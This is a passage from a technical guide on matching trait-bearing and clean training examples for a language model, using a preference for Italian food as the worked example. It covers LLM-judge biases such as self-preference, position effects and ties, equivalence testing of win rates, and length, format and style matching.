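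Keeping the best-scoring half of each set works even if the judge docks every Italian response a point, because an equal penalty doesn't change their order. Both sets then average 7.80. But if the Italian responses really are a point worse, this rule leaves them a point worse. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether the judge is biased, which the researcher has to find out some other way.

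#### When stronger displays lose more points

The penalty may also be larger for stronger displays of the trait. Suppose 500 responses only make an Italian dish their main suggestion and lose half a point each, while another 500 also argue that Italian food is better than the alternatives and lose a point and a half each. With the same cut-off of 7, about 154 of the mild responses and 33 of the strong ones pass. Strong displays fall from half of the trait-bearing set to 18%, so a model trained on the remaining responses will probably have a weaker preference than the researcher intended.

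The filter also makes trait strength correlate with quality. The surviving mild responses have an average true quality of 8.14, and the strong ones 8.94, because only an excellent response can pass the filter despite the larger penalty. This adds a confounder within the trait-bearing set to the quality gap between the two sets. The researcher would not find it by comparing the trait-bearing set with the clean set unless they had recorded how strongly each response showed the trait.

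### Do judges favour their own writing?

The judge might score a response higher or lower because of who wrote it. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own responses more favourably than they deserve. It would do little harm if one model had written both sets, since it would raise the scores of both, but the trait-bearing responses often come from a different writer. Szablewski and colleagues used the same Gemini model to add the Italian food and later check for it. If that model had also scored quality, any self-preference would have raised only the rewritten responses' scores, as in the last row of the table.

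A model may prefer its own answer because it is better, which makes self-preference difficult to measure. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified by better answers. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own worse answer, persisted especially when the judge had got the question wrong.

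Yang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of quality by comparing equally good answers. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged each answer's ten scores and called two answers to the same question an equal-quality pair if their averages were within 0.25 of each other.

This definition is also useful for matching training data, but it is less exact than it looks. The two judges' scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25 points allowed between two responses. To check the rule, three human experts grouped 1,000 responses by quality. Their groups agreed with the rule on 79.8% of pairs, which is respectable given that Yang and colleagues deliberately chose close cases.

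Twenty other models then judged equal-quality pairs that included one of their own answers. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model picked its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted a baseline from pairs written by other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time against 42.2%. A researcher therefore can't assume that a judge will favour examples written by its own model family.

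Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove preferences for a style, but it probably doesn't. In any pair of answers by other models, they could have counted wins for either one, so the baseline should be about half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. That corrects for verdicts that flip with the order of the answers, but not for a judge that favors bullet points and also writes them. Whether the judge favors a style or its own authorship matters little for matching training data, since either bonus would distort the filter.

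#### Holding the answer fixed

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, instead kept the answer the same and changed the judge. Eight models, two from each of four families, answered 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without being shown which model had written them. If a model ranked its own answer second and the other seven judges ranked it fourth on average, its bias was two places.

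All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). On a sample of 100 questions without a rubric, the average was 1.26 places, so the rubric hadn't caused the bias. On another 200 questions, revealing the names of the models that wrote the answers reduced the bias by 0.09 places. Hiding names therefore offers little protection, presumably because the judges respond to something in the writing. Models also favoured answers from their own family by 1.27 places, but that figure includes each model's own answers, so it doesn't show how a judge would treat answers from other models in its family.

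Raw scores matter more than ranks for a filter with a cut-off, and the two gave different results. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, even though it ranked them 2.22 places higher. The most likely explanation is that Terra scores strictly in general. General strictness would lower the scores of both training sets without creating a gap between them, so neither the raw scores nor the ranks measure the exact gap a given judge would introduce.

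The doctors reviewing the answers for Ansari and colleagues had not finished, so a judge that disagreed with the other seven about its own answer may sometimes have been right.

#### The case that it is mostly confusion

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies mistook poor judgement for self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise a better answer, so it will often pick the worse one whoever wrote it. To test this, they took comparisons in which the judge's own answer should have lost and replaced that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. The judges picked the replacement nearly as often as they had picked their own answer. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control.

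More of the self-preference remained on tasks that resemble giving cooking advice. The correction removed about 99% of it on a set of maths problems, but only 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions about truthfulness. Most of the judges were also older and smaller than the ones in the medical study.

The same argument could explain part of the medical result. A confused judge tends to put every answer near the middle of the list. The other judges usually placed the two Qwen models' answers near the bottom, so confusion alone would make the Qwen judges look biased towards themselves. But confusion can't easily explain GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent bias towards itself, because its answers were already near the middle on average. It also can't easily explain why Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, because those answers were usually near the top.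 Self-preference in current judges therefore seems real, though some published figures exaggerate it.

### The wording of the question

A judge's bias can also depend on how the researcher phrases the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. Each model compared pairs of very short stories written by the other family, choosing which was "more creative" and, separately, which was "better". Nik Khah and Bahreini then measured how length affected the choice. A positive number in this table means longer stories won more often, after allowing for how predictable the text was.

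| Fully trained judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | +0.108 | −0.158 |
| Zephyr | +0.202 | +0.175 |

Changing one word in the question reversed OLMo-2's length preference but barely changed Zephyr's. If the Italian responses are shorter than the clean ones, which set OLMo-2 favours could depend entirely on how the question is worded. The experiment used only ten story prompts, and its models had seven billion parameters, so larger judges may be less sensitive to wording. It makes sense to settle the wording before correcting for length, which is a separate problem.

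They also tested each model's basic competence by asking it to choose between a story and the same words in random order. All seven models chose the real story at least 88% of the time when asked which was better, but all five models trained beyond the base stage failed when asked which was more creative, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Even when asked which was better, the models were only 50% to 70% accurate at detecting a story written for a different prompt. A judge that recognises good prose may therefore miss that a recipe ignores the user's request.

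A researcher could run similar tests on the cooking data. Deleting the timings from a clean response should lower its clarity score, and attaching a good recipe to the wrong question should lower its helpfulness score. Replacing the curry with an equally good pasta dish should change neither score. If either changes, the judge is adding or subtracting points for the trait.

### Reducing the bias

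A rubric that leaves out the trait is easy to write, but the judge may not follow it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, which left no room for taste. In programming tasks, most of the 12 judges were still more likely to mark a failure as a pass in their own code than in an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so these mistakes were rare. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

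Pombal and colleagues also found that, in medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria that described a fault than for those that described a merit, and stronger for communication than for accuracy. "Gives a cooking time for each step" is therefore a safer criterion than "is vague" or "has a pleasant tone". Self-preference was also much weaker when judges scored responses than when they chose between two.

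Asking the judge to reason before it answers is a less dependable remedy. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, with some Qwen models becoming more biased. Yang and colleagues also saw the bias rise in some cases. They had more success asking judges to choose the better response on each of five qualities and taking the majority verdict, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in the four strongly biased models they tested.

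#### Scoring a copy without the trait

Another approach is to hide the trait from the judge. A model rewrites each response that recommends Italian food so that it recommends something else, such as a chickpea curry, and the judge scores the rewritten version. The original stays in the training data if the rewritten version passes.

Rewriting can accidentally improve a response, as Reber and colleagues found. A vague Italian recipe could become a precise curry recipe, and the vague original would then pass because the rewrite scored well. Rewriting the clean responses too, perhaps into a third cuisine, would make the comparison fairer. The method doesn't suit a trait such as deferring to mistaken users, because removing that trait also corrects the answer.

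The researcher can also use edited copies only to measure the judge's bias, and not to choose which responses to keep. The researcher scores a few hundred Italian responses and their copies, and the average difference estimates the penalty for the trait. In the worked example, the penalty would be one point, and lowering the Italian cut-off from 7 to 6 would keep half of each set, with a true average of 7.80 in both. If the judge deducts more points for stronger displays of the trait, the researcher would need to estimate separate penalties for mild and strong displays.

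#### More judges, and people

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote, which lowered self-preference without eliminating it. They also found that disagreement between judges helped identify the criteria most prone to bias. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. If every judge deducts a point because the user didn't ask for Italian food, the average score will also be a point too low.

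The judges should preferably come from model families that wrote neither the trait-bearing nor the clean examples. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that the bias may persist because different families are trained on overlapping text.

Human spot checks are the best way to find out whether the judges share a bias, provided that people also read the responses the filter rejected. In the worked example, 34% of the Italian responses have a true quality between 7 and 8. The judge rejects all of them but keeps every clean response in that range. Someone who reads a mix of these responses without seeing the scores should find the two groups equally good, which would show that the judge penalised the trait. If the rejected Italian responses really are worse, the filter is probably working correctly.

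People can be biased against the trait too, and a reader who finds the pasta intrusive may mark down the whole answer. Narrow questions help, such as whether the reader could cook the dish from the instructions. People also disagree about close cases. The three experts who checked the equal-quality pairs reached an agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a small spot check will catch a one-point penalty more easily than a quarter-point one.

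## Checking the match with pairwise win rates

A judge that scores responses one at a time gives many of them the same score, which hides small differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared separate scoring with direct choice on 7,000 pairs of responses. Direct choice reduced ties from 59.8% of the pairs to 3.9% and raised the judge's effective accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%. A researcher who has already filtered both training sets by score can use direct comparisons to look for a quality gap that the scores missed.

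For each prompt in a sample, a judge model reads the prompt, the trait-bearing response and a clean response, and picks the better response or declares a tie. It then compares the same two responses in the opposite order. Judges can favor text from their own model family, so the judge should come from a family that wrote neither response. A win for the trait-bearing response scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The win rate is the average of these scores, first over the two verdicts on each prompt and then over prompts, and it should be close to 50%. The two verdicts on a prompt concern the same responses, so 200 prompts judged in both orders provide only 200 observations.

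### Finding a clean response to the same prompt

When the trait-bearing and clean examples use separate prompts, the training data contains no clean answers to food questions, so the researcher has to make some. The researcher should generate them with the same model, instructions and filter as the clean examples, including any score cut-off that removed weaker examples.

When a model wrote the Italian responses under an instruction to favour Italian food, the same model can usually answer the prompts again without the instruction. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to compare models' values. It gave each of five language models five personas, including a neutral, a Taoist and a corporate one. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the models' scores, so a short instruction can change an answer a lot. An instruction about food might also change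 the tone or cause the model to leave out a step, and the pairwise comparison can detect such side effects if they make the answer better or worse.

When the Italian response is a rewrite of an existing one, the original can serve as the clean response. Editing the Italian food out of a response to make the clean one doesn't work. If the Italian recipe omits the timings, a copy that replaces the pasta with curry will omit them too, and the pair will tie. The win rate would then be 50% even if every clean example in the training data gave timings. The edit could also change the quality by accident, a risk that *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of judge models, also noted.

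If a trait inherently lowers quality, as deferring to mistaken users does, a fair judge of overall quality should give the trait-bearing examples a win rate below 50%. The researcher must then ask the judge to compare only qualities that the trait doesn't affect, such as clarity.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose the Italian response wins exactly 100 of 200 comparisons, with no ties. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%. An ordinary significance test finds no difference from 50%, but the data is also compatible with a true win rate of 56%. The test misses real differences more often when the sample is smaller. With 20 pairs, it would miss a true win rate of 65% about three times in four.

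Researchers make this mistake elsewhere too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. The researchers had not stated in advance, for any of the 16, how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

An equivalence test requires such a margin. Suppose the researcher decides beforehand that a win rate between 45% and 55% is close enough. The researcher then runs two tests, one to rule out a true win rate of 45% or less and one to rule out 55% or more, and concludes that the sets are equivalent only if both succeed. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between 45% and 55%.

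The number of pairs needed for a margin $m$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score for one pair, which is 0.5 if there are no ties. The 1.645 sets the error rate at 5%. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing when the true win rate is exactly 50%. A margin of 5 points needs about 860 pairs, and a margin of 3 points needs about 2,400. With 200 pairs, the researcher could only use a margin of about 10 points.

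Singh's version of the formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.282, which would reduce the 860 pairs to about 620. But with 0.84, each test has a 20% chance of failing, and both must pass, so the overall chance of passing is about 60%. Even 860 pairs are too few if the sets differ slightly. If the true win rate is 52% and the margin is 5 points, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,700 pairs.

The margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gaps between its main groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is smaller than the typical disagreement between human annotators. For training data, the margin should depend on how much of a quality gap the model would learn. In the toy version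 of DPO described earlier, the first push on quality is 10% as strong as the push on the trait at a 55% win rate, and 6% as strong at 53%.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, four models did detectably better in one language than in the other. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin, so the two versions still counted as equivalent.

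### How ties change the numbers

Ties reduce the variance of the scores. If a share $t$ of pairs tie and the rest split evenly, the variance falls from $1/4$ to $(1-t)/4$, and the number of pairs needed falls in proportion. The last column of this table shows how unevenly the untied pairs could split before the overall win rate reached 55%.

| Share of ties | Pairs for a 5-point margin | Pairs for a 3-point margin | Split of untied pairs at a 55% win rate |
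|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 860 | 2,400 | 55 to 45 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,900 | 56 to 44 |
| 40% | 510 | 1,400 | 58 to 42 |
| 60% | 340 | 950 | 62.5 to 37.5 |

Ties reduce the number of pairs the test needs because they make it less demanding. With 60% ties, the Italian responses could win almost five of every eight untied pairs and still be within the margin. To check that the untied pairs split within 5 points of even, a researcher needs about 860 of them, which means judging about 2,100 pairs in total.

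Well-matched responses should produce many ties, because they are almost copies of each other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analysed 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models. But when voters chose between two versions, their votes were more lopsided than the models' overall scores predicted. One explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. In a matched pair of recipes, one of those details is the cuisine, so verdicts other than ties may partly reflect which cuisine the judge prefers.

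Whether a tie is a good sign depends on the pair. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favour answers with citations. A tie is correct if the answers have the same content, and reasonable if people can't choose between them either. It is a mistake if people agree that one is better. To test for such mistakes, the researchers built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs.

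With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time. Under the strictest instruction to ignore citations, which also required ties, it chose it in only 2% of comparisons and called nearly all the others ties. That instruction was a deliberate stress test, but a milder one that put correctness first still cut the rate to 71.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Similarly, a judge told to ignore the cuisine and look only at whether the recipe works could call a tie when the Italian recipe lacks timings, which would keep the win rate near 50%.

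### Order effects

Judging each pair in both orders gives neither response an advantage from its position, but the judge may still favour one position. *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, January 2026) used a judge to compare language models acting as counsellors, and ran each comparison twice with the positions swapped. The model in the first position won 56.8% of the time and the model in the second won 37.5%, so the verdict must have depended on the order in at least 19% of the pairs.

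Chen and colleagues then cut the conversations into stages and alternated between the two models, with a different model going first each time. This narrowed the split to 47.4 to 46.0. But their conversations ran to 40 or 50 turns, and a short recipe would be hard to cut up this way.

A position effect pulls the measured win rate towards 50%. Suppose a judge picks the first response in both orders on half the pairs, and on the rest correctly prefers the Italian response 60% of the time. The measured win rate is 55%. A judge that always picked the first response would give exactly 50% with no spread, and would pass any equivalence test. So a poor judge can make two sets look better matched than they are. The researcher should report both the win rate and how often the same response won in both orders. Chang and colleagues record contradictory verdicts as ties, which doesn't change the win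 rate but hides the position effect unless the researcher counts those verdicts separately.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured order effects on close pairs. Four models summarised 200 newspaper articles at a controlled length, and four judges compared the summaries. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article often reversed the bias. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't find a difference in quality.

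The size of the effect also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of summaries. Of these, 794 consistently favoured the second position and one consistently favoured the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 order-dependent verdicts on the same set, and they were less one-sided.

Allowing ties doesn't solve the problem by itself. It made the judges' overall verdicts less consistent in six of the eight settings that Zarei and colleagues tested, often because a judge called a tie in one order and chose a winner in the other. They got their best results when the judge assessed each quality separately, could call ties, and wrote an analysis of both summaries first. Together, ties and written analysis reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. The judges then called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same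 winner in both on only 9% to 29%. A researcher using this method should plan for the case in the bottom row of the table above.

### How reliable are judges when answers are close?

Judges are less consistent when two responses are close in quality, as they are after matching. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare answers from six models of very different ability, then six answers from a single model. This table shows how often judges changed their verdict when the order of the answers was reversed.

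| Judge | Answers from different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| People | 15% | 33% |

Different people judged the two orders, so the human figures include disagreement between people. Having the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair reduced inconsistency by 16%.

Some of the inconsistency is due to chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, and for one pair 56% did. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the result of all 50. Repeats help a researcher decide which pairs to rewrite. For estimating the overall win rate, using the same number of judge calls on new prompts is more effective, because random errors average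 out over the sample.

The judges also miss differences that people can see. Chen and colleagues asked two professional counsellors to check some of the verdicts. When a strong model faced a weak one, the judge's agreement with the counsellors was nearly perfect (1.00 and 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When both models were strong, it fell to 0.58 and 0.57, although the counsellors still agreed with each other at 0.85. The sample was small, with 120 judgements.

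Before relying on a 50% win rate, a researcher can test the judge on pairs where the correct verdict is known. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges 102 pairs of identical answers, which should tie, and 102 pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Qwen2.5-32B never picked a winner between identical answers. In the other pairs, it found the better answer 82% of the time under neutral instructions but only 59% under strict ones, a weakness that identical pairs alone would not have revealed. A researcher can also reuse the recipes with deleted timings, suggested earlier for testing a judge's scores, by pairing each with its complete version. If the complete recipe wins only 55% of the time, a 50% win rate in the main check is weak evidence that the two sets of examples match on timings.

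### What an average of 50% can hide

Opposite quality gaps can cancel out, as with the dinner and breakfast prompts. If the Italian responses win 60% of comparisons on easy prompts, such as what to do with six eggs, and 40% on an equal number of hard ones, such as dinner for eight with two allergies, their overall win rate is also 50%. Singh found the same kind of cancellation in test scores. In 128 of 145 comparisons where a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, the two models answered different sets of questions correctly.

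A stratified check tests each type of prompt separately. The researcher should choose the types in advance and judge difficulty from the prompt, or from a third response outside the comparison. If the researcher used the clean response's score to judge difficulty, the "hard" group would include prompts on which that response happened to be poor, and the Italian response would look better than it is in that group.

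Each type needs its own full sample. With four types and 860 pairs of each, two perfectly matched sets would pass all four tests only 41% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 1,300 pairs of each type, or about 320 if the margin is 10 points.

The judge also needs testing on each type of prompt. In a larger experiment by Usami and colleagues, a judge given strict instructions picked the known better answer in 80% of comparisons overall, but in only 38% of those about following precise instructions. A check with that judge could miss an Italian recipe that ignores the user's request for a dairy-free dish.

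An average win rate can also hide a quality gap if a bias in the judge cancels it out. Suppose the Italian responses are better written and would win 60% of comparisons with a fair judge, but this judge dislikes unrequested Italian food enough to lower their win rate by 10 percentage points. The win rate is again 50%. Stratifying by difficulty might not reveal the problem, because both effects could be the same size on every prompt.

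Edited copies can measure the judge's dislike of Italian food, as they can with scores. The researcher changes the dish to a curry in some Italian responses and to an Italian dish in some clean responses, then has the judge compare each original with its copy. If editing improves the text, the Italian version will do worse in the first group and better in the second, whereas a dislike of Italian food will lower its win rate in both. Averaging the Italian version's win rates across the two groups gives a rough estimate of the dislike with the effect of editing removed. If the average is 40%, a 50% result in the main check probably means that the Italian responses are better written.

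Another option is to hide the trait from the judge. Zhao and colleagues had a model turn each answer into a record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations. A judge then compared the records and chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. The method cost more than five times as much as a single comparison, and the model that wrote the records did part of the judging when it listed what was missing. A record of a recipe could note the amounts, timings and use of the available ingredients without naming the dish.

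Another check is to sort the Italian responses by how strongly they show the trait. If the win rate falls as the trait gets stronger, but stays level when the trait is hidden from the judge, the judge is penalising the trait. If it falls in both cases, the responses that show the trait strongly are worse written.

### Checking the trained model

All these comparisons test whether the training examples would teach a quality gap. A researcher can also test whether answers changed after training, whatever the reason, by comparing the trained model with its starting model on new prompts, with the same precautions about order, ties and margins.

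Matched data can still produce a worse model. If the Italian and clean responses are equally careless, the win rate between them is 50%, but SFT will teach the model to be careless everywhere. Training can also harm the model in ways the examples don't show, as with Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

A trained model can also pass this check when its training data would fail it. If food questions make up 5% of the test prompts and the model wins only 30% of them but half of the rest, its overall win rate is still 49%. A model that trained too briefly to learn either the preference or the carelessness will also match its starting model, so the researcher needs to measure the expression rate too.

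The model check should therefore report food questions and other questions separately.

| Win rate on food questions | Win rate on other questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No visible change in quality |
| 40% | 50% | The model learned worse answers along with the trait, or the judge dislikes the trait |
| 40% | 40% | Both sets were poor, or training did general damage |
| 50% | 60% | The clean examples improved the model and the trait-bearing ones did not |

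Even separate win rates average over different qualities. Chen and colleagues trained a model to be a better counsellor, and it beat its starting model in 59.5% of comparisons, lost 26% and tied the rest. But it got worse at handling crises, making suggestions and ethics, three of the 12 skills they measured. A cooking model might similarly become clearer but less accurate.

Training a control model on the clean answers from the data check, instead of the Italian ones, makes it easier to identify the cause of a drop in quality. If both models lose to the starting model by the same amount, the trait-bearing examples probably aren't the cause.

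The researcher can also sample several answers to each food question from the trained model and compare those that recommend Italian food with those that don't. If the Italian answers are consistently worse, the model has probably linked the trait to poor quality. This check works only if the expression rate is well below 100%. The judge's dislike of the trait can distort this result too, so the researcher still needs the correction from edited copies.

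## Matching length, format and the source of the responses

A program can count tokens and headings, so researchers can match length and format without relying on a judge. Matching the source of the responses is harder, because the model and instructions that produced a response can leave traces that nobody sees in the text.

### Length bands

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 Italian responses averaging 132 tokens and 1,000 clean ones averaging 192. They sort both sets into bands 50 tokens wide. Within each band, they keep all the responses from whichever set has fewer and randomly choose an equal number from the other.

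| Length in tokens | Italian | Clean | Kept from each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–99 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| 100–149 | 350 | 150 | 150 |
| 150–199 | 250 | 350 | 250 |
| 200–249 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 250–299 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 550 |
| Average length | 132 | 192 | 161 |

The averages are calculated as if every response were in the middle of its band. Both sets now average 161 tokens, but the researcher had to discard 900 of the 2,000 examples to match them. The 450 discarded Italian responses are all shorter than 150 tokens, and the 450 discarded clean ones are all at least that long. If the short responses mostly answered simple questions, such as what to do with six eggs, the researcher has also changed the mix of topics.

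A small length difference remains inside the bands, because the Italian responses tend to sit near the bottom of each band and the clean ones near the top. If the lengths in each set are roughly normally distributed, the clean responses will be about 5 tokens longer on average. Bands 20 tokens wide would reduce that to less than one token. The narrower bands are probably worth using for DPO, since Park and colleagues' models learned from a length gap smaller than 5 tokens.

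When the two sets share prompts, the researcher has to match within each pair, which can mean discarding many more examples. If the two lengths in a pair were unrelated, only about 185 of the 1,000 pairs would have both responses in the same length band. At most 550 pairs could be kept. The real number should be in between, because a question that needs a long answer usually gets one from both writers.

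Regenerating the mismatched responses with a target length avoids these losses. The researcher tells the writer to aim for 150 to 199 tokens, counts the tokens in the response, and tries again if it misses the range. The writer may pad an answer to reach the target, so the regenerated responses need to go back through the quality checks.

### Headings, lists and tone

The simplest way to match formatting is to strip the headings, bullet points and bold text from both sets. This loses no examples, but it teaches the model to write plain paragraphs, and a long recipe is harder to follow without numbered steps.

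Otherwise the researcher counts each kind of formatting and makes the counts similar. Dropping examples until they match discards many of them, because five length bands combined with the presence or absence of headings, lists and bold text make 40 groups. Editing the formatting keeps more examples. If 70% of the clean recipes have numbered steps and only 30% of the Italian ones do, a program or a model can add numbers to some of the Italian recipes without changing the words.

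For pairs, it makes sense to use the relative difference in length. A difference of 20 tokens matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but a lot between answers of 20 and 40. Dividing the difference by the sum of the two lengths gives 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. A researcher could reject any pair with a ratio above, say, 0.1.

Tone, including the use of exclamation marks, is another feature to match. A model can label each response as negative, neutral or enthusiastic, and the researcher can then balance the number of responses with each label between the trait-bearing and clean examples. Released models have picked up such style cues from their training data, so the extra work is probably worthwhile.

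### Minimal rewriting

Minimal rewriting starts from a clean response and changes only what the trait requires, so most features match without anyone having to list them. The researcher first filters the clean responses for quality. A model is then told to rewrite each one, changing the recommended dish and whatever follows from it but keeping the order, level of detail, formatting and typos. A program compares the two texts and rejects the rewrite if the length or formatting changed too much. Finally, a person reads a sample of the changed passages.

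The matched pasta e ceci recipe shown earlier is a good rewrite of the curry, with frying instructions that differ by only one ingredient. But a rewrite can change too little. If the model turns a curry into a risotto but keeps the ten minutes of simmering, the rice will be hard. The bad recipe would still pass the program's check because the two texts are almost identical. The researcher therefore has to check both that the new dish works and that nothing else changed.

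The method works well for traits that occupy a few words or sentences. It works less well for deference to mistaken users, because the whole answer may depend on whether the assistant accepts the user's premise. Rewriters also improve responses by accident, as Reber and colleagues found, so the clean responses may need rewriting too.

### What leaderboards do about length

Rankings of language models have had the same problem for years. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the results depended heavily on length. The baseline model should score 50% against itself, but it scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

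They corrected for this with a logistic regression, fitted to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test and $b$ is the baseline. The term $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the difference in their general strength, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, which can affect the two models differently. The middle term depends on the difference in length, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The tanh flattens out, so each additional token matters less as the difference grows. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. The two scores above became 51.6% and 41.9%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and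 that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

AlpacaEval's judge and baseline are both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so it is a dated test for current models, but researchers still use the corrected score. Wizwand's *Instruction Following Evaluation on AlpacaEval 2.0 (test)*, which collects published results, lists several from February 2026.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed comparing answers of similar length instead of correcting the score afterwards. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, they had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word interval up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same interval. Hu and colleagues published the method in conference proceedings in November 2025.

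They tested both methods on GPT-4's answers under three instructions, one of which asked for concise answers. AdapAlpaca's win rates were within about 1 percentage point of those from people's choices, while the length-controlled regression's were off by 7 to 24 points. That comparison is unfair to the regression, because it is supposed to remove the effect of length and the people had compared answers of different lengths. Measured against people's choices between answers of similar length, the regression was off by about 2 to 10 points, which is still worse than AdapAlpaca but by much less.

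Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has controlled for formatting as well as length since August 2024, when LMSYS, the group behind it, introduced style control (LMSYS, 2024). Arena gives each model a strength score, fitted so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one model to the other. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to this fit. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

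Style control is still used, but not on every leaderboard. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) recorded in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently, so the search ranking would return to the ordinary method by default. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also included style control.

#### What carries over to training data

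A regression that adjusts scores for length can't fix training data, because the model trains on the responses themselves. AdapAlpaca's approach applies more directly, since it matches the lengths of the responses before comparing them.

A regression is still useful for interpreting a win rate. Suppose the Italian responses win 50% of comparisons but are 60 tokens shorter, and every extra 50 tokens adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the judge picks a response. The length difference then lowers the Italian responses' log-odds by 0.48. At equal length they would win about 62% of the time, so there is a quality gap in their favour despite the 50% win rate.

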